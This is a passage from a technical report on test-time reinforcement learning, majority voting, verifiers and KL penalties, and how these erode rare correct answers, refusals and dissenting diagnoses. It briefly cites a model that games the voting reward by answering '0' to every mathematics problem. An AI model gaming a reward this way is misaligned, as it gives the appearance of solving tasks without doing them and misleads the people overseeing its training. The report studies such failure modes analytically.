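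Wrong labels can also do less damage than expected. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared a run trained on majority votes with a run trained on the true answers. Their accuracy on the training questions was indistinguishable through step 15, because wrong votes on different questions tend to push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct votes reinforce one another. This cancellation helps general skill more than any one minority answer. If majority voting rejected the minority answer on a thousand medical questions in a row, the errors would share a direction, and there would be no reason to expect them to cancel.

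He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on small sets of questions avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong, and they consider test-time training a safe use of the method. On larger sets, a model can learn to give answers that win the vote without solving the problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and receives the full reward because its answers always match.

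### The correct-answer extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with TTRL on four mathematics benchmarks. They recorded the share of correct responses to each problem throughout training to look for losses that an average would hide.

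They count a problem as degraded if at least half of the early responses were correct and the share of correct responses later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They count it as learned if that share started below 15% and ended at 50% or above. In the pooled results for the three models on two of the benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned, a ratio of 31 to 1.

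Two features of the count inflate that ratio. First, a problem that goes from 20% correct to 100% counts as having no significant change, not as "learned", because it did not start low enough. Second, the degradation is very uneven across models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably. Since MATH-500 has 500 problems and AIME 2025 only 30, Llama's results on MATH-500 account for more than three quarters of all the degraded cases.

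Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy conceals the damage, since Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% while accuracy fell on more than half of the problems. These figures are hard to reconcile. The sizes of the problem categories and the average drop in each imply that at most about 31% of Llama's responses were correct at the end of training. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives at most 74%, against a reported 81.0%. The pass@1 scores and the problem counts may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings. It follows from the arithmetic of voting that an average can rise while particular answers vanish, but this experiment is weaker evidence for the size of the effect than the headline result suggests.

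Among the Llama problems on MATH-500 that ended badly, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of early training steps and almost never in the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. They detect it through the flip rate, or how often a question's winning answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate is high while no answer dominates and collapses once one does. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples were correct during the high-flip phase and 3.3% after the collapse.

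A developer can compute the flip rate without knowing any correct answers, so it is a practical warning sign. However, it shows only that one answer has come to dominate, not whether that answer is correct.

### Paying minority answers a small reward

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which adds three mechanisms to TTRL. The first reduces the reward on questions whose label is unstable. Under the paper's formula, the reward falls by at least 30% if the label changed in three of the last five steps. (The abstract instead describes reducing the reward as labels change less often.) The second gives a small positive reward to minority answers with at least eight of the 32 votes. The third usually skips the update on questions that were once contested but now have a dominant answer, so that training does not entrench a possible mistake.

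The table gives average pass@1, in percent, over the four benchmarks. It includes two rival methods that Lin and colleagues tested: SCOPE, which takes account of the model's confidence at each reasoning step, and CoVerRL, which trains the model to check answers as well as produce them.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
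| TTRL with reward scaling | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| TTRL with minority reward | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| TTRL with skipped updates | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard (all three) | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |

Each mechanism helped alone, and the combination did best on both Qwen models, though its lead on Qwen3-4B is too small to mean much. SCOPE did better on Llama, mainly because it scored 61.7% against 57.3% on MATH-500. CoVerRL did best on AMC for Qwen2.5-7B and on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-4B. The paper's most striking figure is a 54% relative gain over TTRL on AIME 2025. That test has 30 problems, so the rise from 15.6% to 24.1% amounts to between two and three more correct answers.

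The effect on lost answers was larger. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a notable decline fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of learned problems stayed at 1% or less.

The minority reward would do little for the rare responses this report is about. A dissenting diagnosis with a 5% share averages 1.6 votes out of 32 and reaches eight in about one of every 7,000 rounds of voting. An answer with a 20% share reaches eight in about 30% of rounds, but it still gets nothing unless the flip rate is above 0.3, meaning that the winning answer has changed at least twice in the last five steps. When one answer holds a steady 80%, the winner almost never changes, so the reward protects close competitors for first place but not a stable minority.

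*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Removing that dependence requires information from another source, such as labels from a different model or a check that ignores how common an answer is. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an external tool can overrule a common but wrong answer.

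### How early the winner is fixed

Hwang and colleagues asked whether one can predict which answer will take over before training begins. For each model, they used 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and trained until one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached that point, and no other answer overtook the winner afterwards.

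The contest is close only when two answers start nearly level. In that case, a few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. For a model with a separate score for each answer, Hwang and colleagues prove that when training steps are small,

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > g / (s√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), η is the effective step size and s measures the noise in the votes. In one of their simulated examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Steps a quarter as large would double the threshold and cut its chance to about 15%. Smaller steps thus make the outcome less a matter of luck, but they do so by favouring whichever answer already leads. An answer that starts well behind has almost no chance at any reasonable step size.

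In a real network, updates to other answers and other questions also shift the gap, because they all change the same weights. Hwang and colleagues measured this influence before training and included it in their forecasts. The forecasts did better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although their probabilities were not always well calibrated. When 64 questions shared the weights, the answer that started in the lead won 68% of the time, compared with a predicted 83% for the same questions without shared weights.

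This influence may explain why the problems that Lin and colleagues counted as degraded got worse. By definition, at least half of the early responses to those problems were correct, so a vote on each problem alone should usually have favoured the correct answer. If votes on other problems pushed the shared weights against that answer, part of the apparent selection loss is interference loss.

A developer could use the forecasts before training to find which questions are still open and reserve scarce human labels for those. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Hwang and colleagues tested only single-letter answers, with no KL penalty and no reward for exploration, so the law may not hold for long free-form responses.

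### Learning from the whole spread of answers

Majority voting reduces dozens of responses to one label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this discards correct answers whenever they are not the most frequent. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) instead treat every distinct answer as a possible label, compute a training update for each, and combine the updates, giving more weight to more frequent answers. If the top answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, the method treats all the responses as wrong and trains the model to make them less likely. Throughout training, it also gives less weight to questions on which the original model's answers showed little agreement.

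Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average pass@1 was 38.0% before training, 42.2% after TTRL, 51.0% after RESTRAIN and 51.4% after training on the true answers. The gap between the last two was larger for a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, which scored 35.8% after RESTRAIN and 39.6% after training on the true answers. Accuracy with TTRL improved at first and then collapsed after about 50 steps, while accuracy with RESTRAIN remained stable.

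Weighting the answers by frequency was the most important component. Without it, the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Giving every answer equal weight made training collapse even sooner than majority voting did, because most rare answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, and equal weighting protects them along with the correct ones.

RESTRAIN slows the loss of a minority answer but does not prevent it. Suppose two answers have shares of 80% and 20%, and the weights equal the shares. The majority label pushes the minority answer down with a weight of 0.8, and the minority label pushes it up with a weight of 0.2. The two pushes are equally strong before weighting, so the net push is downward, at 60% of its strength under majority voting. For a minority answer with a 5% share, it is 90%. Yu and colleagues measured average accuracy and stability, but not how long correct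 minority answers survived.

### From mathematical answers to refusal and dissent

All of these experiments used questions with a definite answer, mostly in mathematics, and none measured refusals or dissenting judgments. The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that a developer can put to a vote, but it affects the two kinds of rarity very differently.

A refusal that is rarely needed is usually still the majority response to the requests that call for it. If a model refuses the nerve-agent request in 90% of samples, refusal wins a majority vote among nine samples 99.9% of the time, and training on the result strengthens it. Voting puts a refusal at risk when the model gives it in less than half of its samples, perhaps because someone has disguised the request. If the request is missing from the training prompts, there is no vote on it, and the refusal can be weakened only by interference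 from everything else the model learns.

The result also depends on how the program counts votes. A program written for mathematics compares final answers, so it might discard a refusal, which has none, before the vote. If the program compares wording instead, ten differently worded refusals could lose to three identical answers that comply. Developers would need a classifier that groups responses by what they do, such as refusing or complying.

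Majority voting affects the dissenting diagnosis most, because that diagnosis is in the minority on every vote. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so nothing of value is lost when a model becomes certain of a correct majority answer. But when the evidence on a medical question is divided, a model that gives the dissenting diagnosis in 20% of its samples may be representing that division accurately. Majority voting would then introduce an error by turning a well-founded 80% into certainty, even if the usual diagnosis is the likelier one.

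## Selecting training examples with a verifier

A verifier accepts or rejects each output on its merits, however often the model produces it, whereas a vote accepts an answer because other samples agree with it. The verifier can be a program that runs tests on code, a proof checker, a person or another model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) formally assumes that whether one example passes is independent of whether the others pass.

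Majority voting breaks this rule. So does keeping the top 10% of outputs by preference score, because a good output is rejected whenever enough others score higher. A model that selects its own outputs by the probability it assigns them may assess each one separately, but this method still favours common answers because that probability is a measure of frequency.

### Why a valid minority answer can survive

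If a theorem has two valid proofs, a model might give the standard one in 60% of its samples, an unusual one in 10% and an invalid proof in the other 30%. A perfect proof checker removes the invalid proofs. The standard proof then makes up 86% of the remaining samples and the unusual one 14%, which is the same six-to-one ratio as before. If the next model reproduces those frequencies, all its proofs pass the checker, and the unusual proof's share stays at 14% apart from random drift.

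A verifier can even make a rare response common. Suppose that, on average, only one in 1,000 of a model's samples for a theorem contains a valid proof. If a batch includes such a sample, the verifier accepts it and rejects the failed attempts, so the next model trains only on valid proofs of that theorem. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of including at least one.

### The acceptance ratio

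All this assumes that the verifier accepts every valid output equally often. Real checks may not. A test program might time out on an unusual but correct algorithm, or a human reader might doubt a proof that looks unfamiliar. If a is the acceptance rate of the rare behaviour and b that of its rival, one round of selection changes the odds of the rare behaviour to

new odds = old odds × a/b.

A behaviour with a 20% share has odds of 0.25. If the verifier accepts it 50% of the time and its rival 90% of the time, the odds fall to 0.139 after one round, a share of 12%. After five rounds the share is 1.3%. The table starts from the same 20% share and keeps the rival's acceptance rate at 90%.

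| Acceptance rate of the rare behaviour | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 85% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| 70% | 16% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.07% |

The effect depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. A verifier that accepts 5% and 9% has the same effect as one that accepts 50% and 90%, except that it leaves fewer examples and so increases sampling loss.

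The formula also applies when a behaviour is nearly certain but the requests that call for it are rare. Suppose a model refuses the nerve-agent request in 99% of samples, and the verifier accepts 50% of the refusals and 90% of the compliant replies. The model still refuses 84% of the time after five rounds, but only 22% after ten. Selecting examples by majority vote instead would have preserved the refusal.

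### How much checking is enough

Feng and colleagues asked how bad a verifier can be before it stops helping. In their theory a generator labels examples and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The verifier accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples if (1 − p)·φ > p·ψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

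They prove that a linear classifier trained on unlimited data is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. With a verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the generator can be wrong almost three times out of four and the new model will still be perfectly accurate.

Like the odds formula, the threshold depends on a ratio of acceptance rates, but here the rates are for correct and incorrect labels. The classifier gives each input one label and only has to learn which label is in the majority after filtering, so the theory doesn't cover inputs with more than one valid answer.

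Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to compute the eigenvalues (a set of numbers that characterises a matrix) of small matrices. Its most likely answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. Among 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was accurate for only 19.2%. New transformers trained on 10 million of this generator's unchecked answers did worse than the generator itself. Selecting the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy, and transformers still beat the generator when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers.

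A verifier can only choose among the answers the model produces, so *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds an outside source of answers. In each round, the model answers every prompt k times, and a perfect verifier keeps the correct answers. Prompts with no correct answer go to a labeller, such as a person, who needs to get only some fixed share β of them right, and nobody has to check which ones. The new model trains on the model's correct answers and, with a low weight, on the labeller's answers.

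They prove that the model's error rate falls below any chosen level ε after roughly log(1/ε)/β rounds. If the labeller is right 10% of the time, the full formula gives 74 rounds to get below 1% error, with 175 samples per prompt for a set of 7,000. The proof works because a single correct answer from the labeller gives the next model a reasonable chance of repeating it, and the check then selects it. It also assumes that a model can fit its training data exactly, however little weight an example has.

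Amin and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2 2B over five rounds. The labeller was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed total number of attempts and used them all on the failed problems. The table shows the results on 374 training problems in Python.

| Method | Correct in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Training on all outputs | 22.7% | 39.6% |
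| Training on correct outputs only | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct outputs and the labeller's answers | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Unfiltered training left the average unchanged, but the model lost the ability to solve 30% of the problems even once in 32 attempts, because the lost solutions were rare responses. The filter prevented most of that loss and made correct answers far more common on problems the model could already sometimes solve. It did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once. The labeller did increase that number, mostly because it attempted the failed problems. When it made the same number of attempts on randomly chosen problems, the model could solve 74.9% of problems at least once.

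The gains were mostly confined to the training problems. On unseen programming problems, the filter alone reached 32.0% and the full method 32.8%. The gap was wider on unseen grade-school mathematics problems, where the filter alone reached 37.1% and the full method 44.6%.

The theorem also does not require variety, so a model that gives the same correct answer every time fully satisfies it. The attention to failed prompts is the useful part for rare occasions, because without it a prompt with no passing output drops out of the training set.

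### When a model selects its own text

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested self-training without any outside check. The experiments used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, far larger than those in most collapse experiments. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and continued its training on them. It wrote some texts from scratch and continued others from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one.

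They also had the smaller model write three times as much text and keep a third of it, chosen by the model's own perplexity. After one round, the average was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable. None of these beat the original 59.9. As a control, they trained the same model on a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of its normal training, and its average rose to 60.6. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on information that people put into the process. However, the drops are small, and six benchmark averages would barely change if a rare behaviour were lost.

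Feng and colleagues found a case where self-selection did help. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 itself gave the lowest perplexity produced a better model than the generator. Selecting by the perplexity of a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. They suggest self-selection favoured examples that were easy to learn, and note that the larger pool of articles also added new information. Favouring easy examples helps average quality but is likely to make unusual summaries less likely to be selected.

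The result for Llama-3 shows that a model that writes better summaries is not necessarily better at verifying them. But it is weak evidence about model judges in general, because the researchers only measured how well Llama-3 predicted each summary and never asked it to apply any criteria.

### Convergence to the verifier's own view

An outside verifier brings in information, but it brings in its errors as well. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with linear regression. The data follow y = x·θ* + noise, and the model has to estimate the true coefficients θ*. The verifier has its own best guess, θ_c, and a tolerance r. It accepts an example if

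|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r·‖x‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c allows for ordinary noise. In each round the model generates examples, the verifier filters them and the next model estimates the coefficients from those that passed.

In the simplest version, the model estimates a single average. Suppose the true average is 0, individual values vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts anything between −1 and 2. The true average is well inside that range but below its midpoint of 0.5, so a model that starts with the correct estimate of 0 loses more low values than high ones to the filter. With large samples, its estimate moves to 0.23 after one round, 0.35 after two and 0.42 after three. A model that had too little data and started at 0.8 improves to 0.66 after one round. Both estimates converge to 0.5.

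Yi and colleagues prove the same for regression. With θ_k as the estimate after k rounds,

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant below 1. If the samples grow without limit from round to round, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to θ_c, which they call the verifier's knowledge centre. The tolerance r changes only the speed, and a stricter verifier brings the model to the same place sooner. In a simulation of 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimates moved to the verifier's centre and not to the truth.

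They then tested the idea on handwritten digits, starting with an image generator trained on only 500 real pictures. The verifier was a network that estimated the probability that a picture was real, and the strongest version was trained on all 60,000 pictures in the collection. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10% of generated pictures that the verifier rated most realistic for each digit and retrained the generator on them. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated and real pictures are more alike. The best retrained model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 pictures. Without a verifier, the pictures degraded severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

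Each digit needed a quota because the easily generated digits would otherwise have filled the training set. This is like reserving places for rare occasions, where the occasion is the requested digit. The quota does not protect rare responses, which here are unusual ways of writing the same digit. Yi and colleagues attribute the final plateau partly to the 500 starting pictures and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of picture that were harder to generate.

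Their language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small model first trained on an eighth of a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Over 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept for training the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human versions. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no real gain. The model wrote only its most probable summary of each article, so no rare response reached the verifier. The word-overlap score would also have penalised good summaries that used unusual words.

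The convergence theorem tracks how far the coefficients are from their true values, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces quality and diversity to a single number. In the example with a single average, the spread of the generated values stays at 1 by assumption, so the calculation cannot show the tails disappearing.

### Keeping only the highest-rated outputs

Both experiments by Yi and colleagues ranked outputs and kept a fixed share, so they did not quite meet the independence requirement. This matters over many rounds. Suppose each model learns both the average and the spread of a bell curve. If the developer keeps the half of the outputs nearest the centre, the spread falls to 38% of its original value after one round and 14% after two, because the developer discards half of the outputs each round, however similar they have become. If the developer instead accepts everything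 within two of the original standard deviations of the centre, the spread is still 82% of its original value after two rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses selection by preference. In its example, an image service offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures later become training data. If every output x has a reward r(x) and people choose among many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds between two outputs therefore change by a factor of e to the power of their difference in reward. This factor is equivalent to the ratio of two acceptance rates, so a reward difference of 0.59 has the same effect as acceptance rates of 50% and 90%.

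Small differences in reward compound over repeated rounds. If a valid answer has a 20% share and its reward is only 0.1 lower than the alternative's, its share falls to 18% after one round and 0.5% after forty. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of such curation give the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so the equivalent penalty weakens with every round. They prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions relative to each other. If a verifier accepts every valid output equally often, all valid outputs share the highest reward, so their relative proportions are preserved.

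A reward can break such a tie by accident. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes. They selected pictures by how confident a classifier was about the class, whichever class it was. The proportions of the classes drifted further apart over ten rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

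The proportions stayed roughly equal when real pictures made up two thirds of the training data. The mixture formula explains why. If each training set contains λ curated examples for every real one, a behaviour's share is at least 1/(1 + λ) of its share in the real data. With λ = ½ that minimum is two thirds, so a behaviour that makes up 0.5% of the real data keeps at least 0.33%, however biased the selection. But the minimum is low when real data are scarce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter curators who deliberately chose misleading examples.

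A growing pool gives no such floor and only slows the loss, as with the filtered diagnoses earlier. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that variety still shrinks to zero if each new batch contains only the outputs nearest to one fixed target. The variance after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ measures how much variety the selection removes. With ψ = 0.5, doubling the number of rounds lowers this upper limit by about 29%.

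Qiao and colleagues were thinking of institutions such as hospitals that cannot share their records. A hospital that checks generated cases against its own patients may reject a valid case because none of those patients had a similar one. To simulate this, they divided real pictures very unevenly among ten parties and tested several selection methods over ten rounds. In the table, recall is the share of the variety in the real pictures that the generated pictures cover.

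| Selection method | FID, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | FID, faces | Recall, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 102 | 0.40 | 87 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the overall centre | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the statistical spread | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Shared average reference | 85 | 0.57 | 75 | 0.62 |
| Combined scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

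On CIFAR-10, all three methods with a local reference preserved less variety than random selection did. They did better on faces, which are similar enough that even a skewed reference is informative. The last two methods combine information from all ten parties without exchanging the pictures. This gave them a more complete reference, so their advantage is mainly evidence that a verifier's coverage matters. The ordinary selection methods also reduced collapse when every party held a representative sample.

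### Refusals, doubts and dissent

These verifiers compared outputs with a correct answer, a human summary or real pictures. No program can check in general whether a refusal, a doubt or a dissent was warranted, and a program that checks something else instead can do serious damage. If it accepts only completed tasks, it rejects every refusal. A model that refuses the nerve-agent request 99% of the time still has a 47% chance of complying at least once in 64 samples, and only the compliant replies would then be accepted as examples for that request. A program that compares final answers never accepts "I don't know", so it removes that response from the data in a single round.

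Refusal is the easier behaviour to verify when the developer knows in advance which requests call for it. Someone can write dangerous requests and label them, so the verifier only has to check that the reply withholds the instructions. This method does not cover disguised requests or those that nobody anticipated.

Even a perfect check can cause selection loss for a dissenting diagnosis. Suppose that among patients with the same symptoms, later tests confirm the usual diagnosis in 80% and the dissenting one in 20%, and that the model gives the two diagnoses in those proportions. The developer keeps only the answers that match the patient's test result. Usual diagnoses pass 80% of the time and dissenting ones 20% of the time, so the dissenting share falls from 20% to 5.9% after one round and 1.5% after two. The model becomes far too certain of the usual diagnosis, even though every accepted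 answer is correct.

The developer can avoid this by keeping exactly one accepted answer per patient. Since the accepted answer always matches the test result, one in five of the kept answers will be a dissent. This requires enough samples for each patient. With eight samples, 17% of the patients who need a dissenting answer get none, but with 32 almost all of them get one.

Often no later test can show whether an answer was right, so the verifier has to be a person or a model with a rubric, a list of written criteria. The wording of the criteria then affects the acceptance ratio. "Agrees with current guidelines" counts directly against dissent, whereas "follows from the evidence in the case" need not. Small biases also multiply across criteria. If a dissenting answer has a 95% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria and the usual answer has a 99% chance, their chances of meeting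 all five are 77% and 95%. Dissenting answers that start with a 20% share then fall to about 8% in five rounds.

Using several judges helps only if the rule for combining their verdicts is permissive. Suppose two independent judges each accept 50% of warranted dissents and 90% of usual answers. Requiring both to accept an answer lowers these rates to 25% and 81%, which leaves dissents rarer relative to usual answers than one judge would. If one acceptance is enough, the rates rise to 75% and 99%, so dissents are better represented, but more bad answers also get through. Judges trained on similar data will also tend to reject the same dissents, so a second judge may add little.

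None of these experiments measured how often a human or model judge rejects a warranted refusal or dissent, so a developer has to measure this before relying on the judge. This requires collecting cases that experts have already settled and comparing how often the judge accepts warranted dissents and usual answers. Distinguishing an acceptance rate of 85% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 cases of each kind. Because warranted dissents are rare, finding 350 of them may be the hardest part.

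## Training objectives that reward diversity

A verifier that accepts all valid answers at the same rate leaves their proportions unchanged, but it does not restore an answer that has become rarer by chance. To make such answers more common again, developers can change the training objective to favour variety. Some methods change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Others change the reward, the sampling of prompts, or the choice of examples that the model learns to prefer.

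### The direction of the KL penalty

With the KL penalty that keeps a model near a frozen copy of the original, reinforcement learning maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL and the opposite one, KL(π₀‖π), the forward KL. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, the optimum under the reverse penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

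Suppose the original model gives the usual diagnosis in 95% of samples and dissents in 5%, and that the usual diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and the dissent 0. Under the reverse penalty, the odds of dissent again fall by a factor of e^(1/β). Under the forward penalty, the dissenting share q satisfies

β · (0.05 − q) = q · (1 − q).

| Penalty strength β | Dissent with reverse KL | Dissent with forward KL |
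|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 420,000 | 0.46% |
| 0.01 | Effectively zero | 0.05% |

The penalty for losing the dissent entirely is small under reverse KL but infinite under forward KL. Some dissent therefore always remains with the forward penalty, although at β = 0.01 it is down to one answer in 2,000.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that no fixed KL penalty works in every case. If the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability ends up on the best one. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Their experiments on competition mathematics used GRPO, a standard algorithm of the group-average kind described earlier, and accuracy eventually collapsed with either penalty.

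In most experiments, the direction of the KL penalty matters. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model trained with reverse KL solved problems in a single style, while one trained with forward KL used several. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, fell with reverse KL and with no penalty. The paper describes its forward penalty as an "anchor dataset" because training keeps revisiting what the original model knew. This protects only the behaviours in the dataset, and a few answers to the medical question may include no dissent.

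A developer might prefer to match a better target than the original model, such as that model's valid outputs in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reverse KL to this target is infinite for any model that gives an invalid output even a tiny probability, whereas the forward KL is finite. But *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that forward KL requires samples from the target, which are usually impractical to obtain.

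In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, reverse KL gave better results than forward KL in mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than was useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that ordinary fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, but towards the new examples, which can pull probability away from older behaviours. Forward KL therefore protects a rare response only if the target distribution includes it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that a KL term preserved diversity but lowered training accuracy.

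### Entropy bonuses and confident predictions

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y).

An entropy bonus adds λ·H(π) to the reward, which favours equal shares regardless of the original ones. If the two diagnoses earn the same reward, the bonus moves the model from 95% and 5% to 50% each. If the usual diagnosis earns 1 and the dissenting one earns 0, the odds of dissent settle at e^(−1/λ), so keeping dissent at 5% requires λ = 0.34. But every other answer with a reward of 0 then gets the same share as the dissenting diagnosis. With ten zero-reward answers, including the dissenting one, the usual diagnosis falls to 66%.

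Truncated Cross Entropy (TCE) changes the loss in a different way. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, observed that models are more confident about text they generated themselves than about new text, and they proposed ignoring the predictions that are already confident. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the loss is

TCE(p) = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ.

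The threshold γ was set to 0.9. Suppose a model gives the usual diagnosis 95% of the time. On the word that names the diagnosis, it then learns nothing from examples with the usual diagnosis, but each example with a different diagnosis still counts in full. Training lowers the probability of the usual diagnosis to 90%, where the usual examples count again, so other diagnoses settle at about 10%. If a batch contains no other diagnoses, this loss leaves their probability unchanged, whereas the ordinary loss would push it towards zero. But a mistaken diagnosis with a 1% share would also rise to about 10%.

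Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested TCE on two models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama and Gemma families. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added one new batch of human text. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one. On the oldest batch, the Llama model's accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and after about three rewritings with TCE. From this they conclude that TCE lengthens the time before failure by a factor of more than 2.3.

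That figure comes from one test of one small model, and the paper's conclusion gives 1.7 times. The wider results are less impressive. Over the whole run on Wikipedia text, the Llama model's average on three tests fell by 6.5 points with the ordinary loss and by 6.7 with TCE. TCE finished ahead, at 61.1% against 59.4%, because it was ahead before any synthetic text entered the data, though its lead on the factual test grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points. In a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but with 0.80 the curve's spread could grow without limit or vanish early.

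### Rewards for novelty and rarity

A novelty reward gives more credit to outputs that differ from the others in their group. EVOL-RL, the method that Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, propose, combines one with majority voting. For a response whose reasoning has a novelty score u between 0 and 1 relative to the others with the same voting result, the reward is

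r = 0.5 + 0.5u if its answer won the vote, and r = −1 + 0.5u if it lost.

They also add an entropy bonus and loosen the limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of a rare, highly rewarded response.

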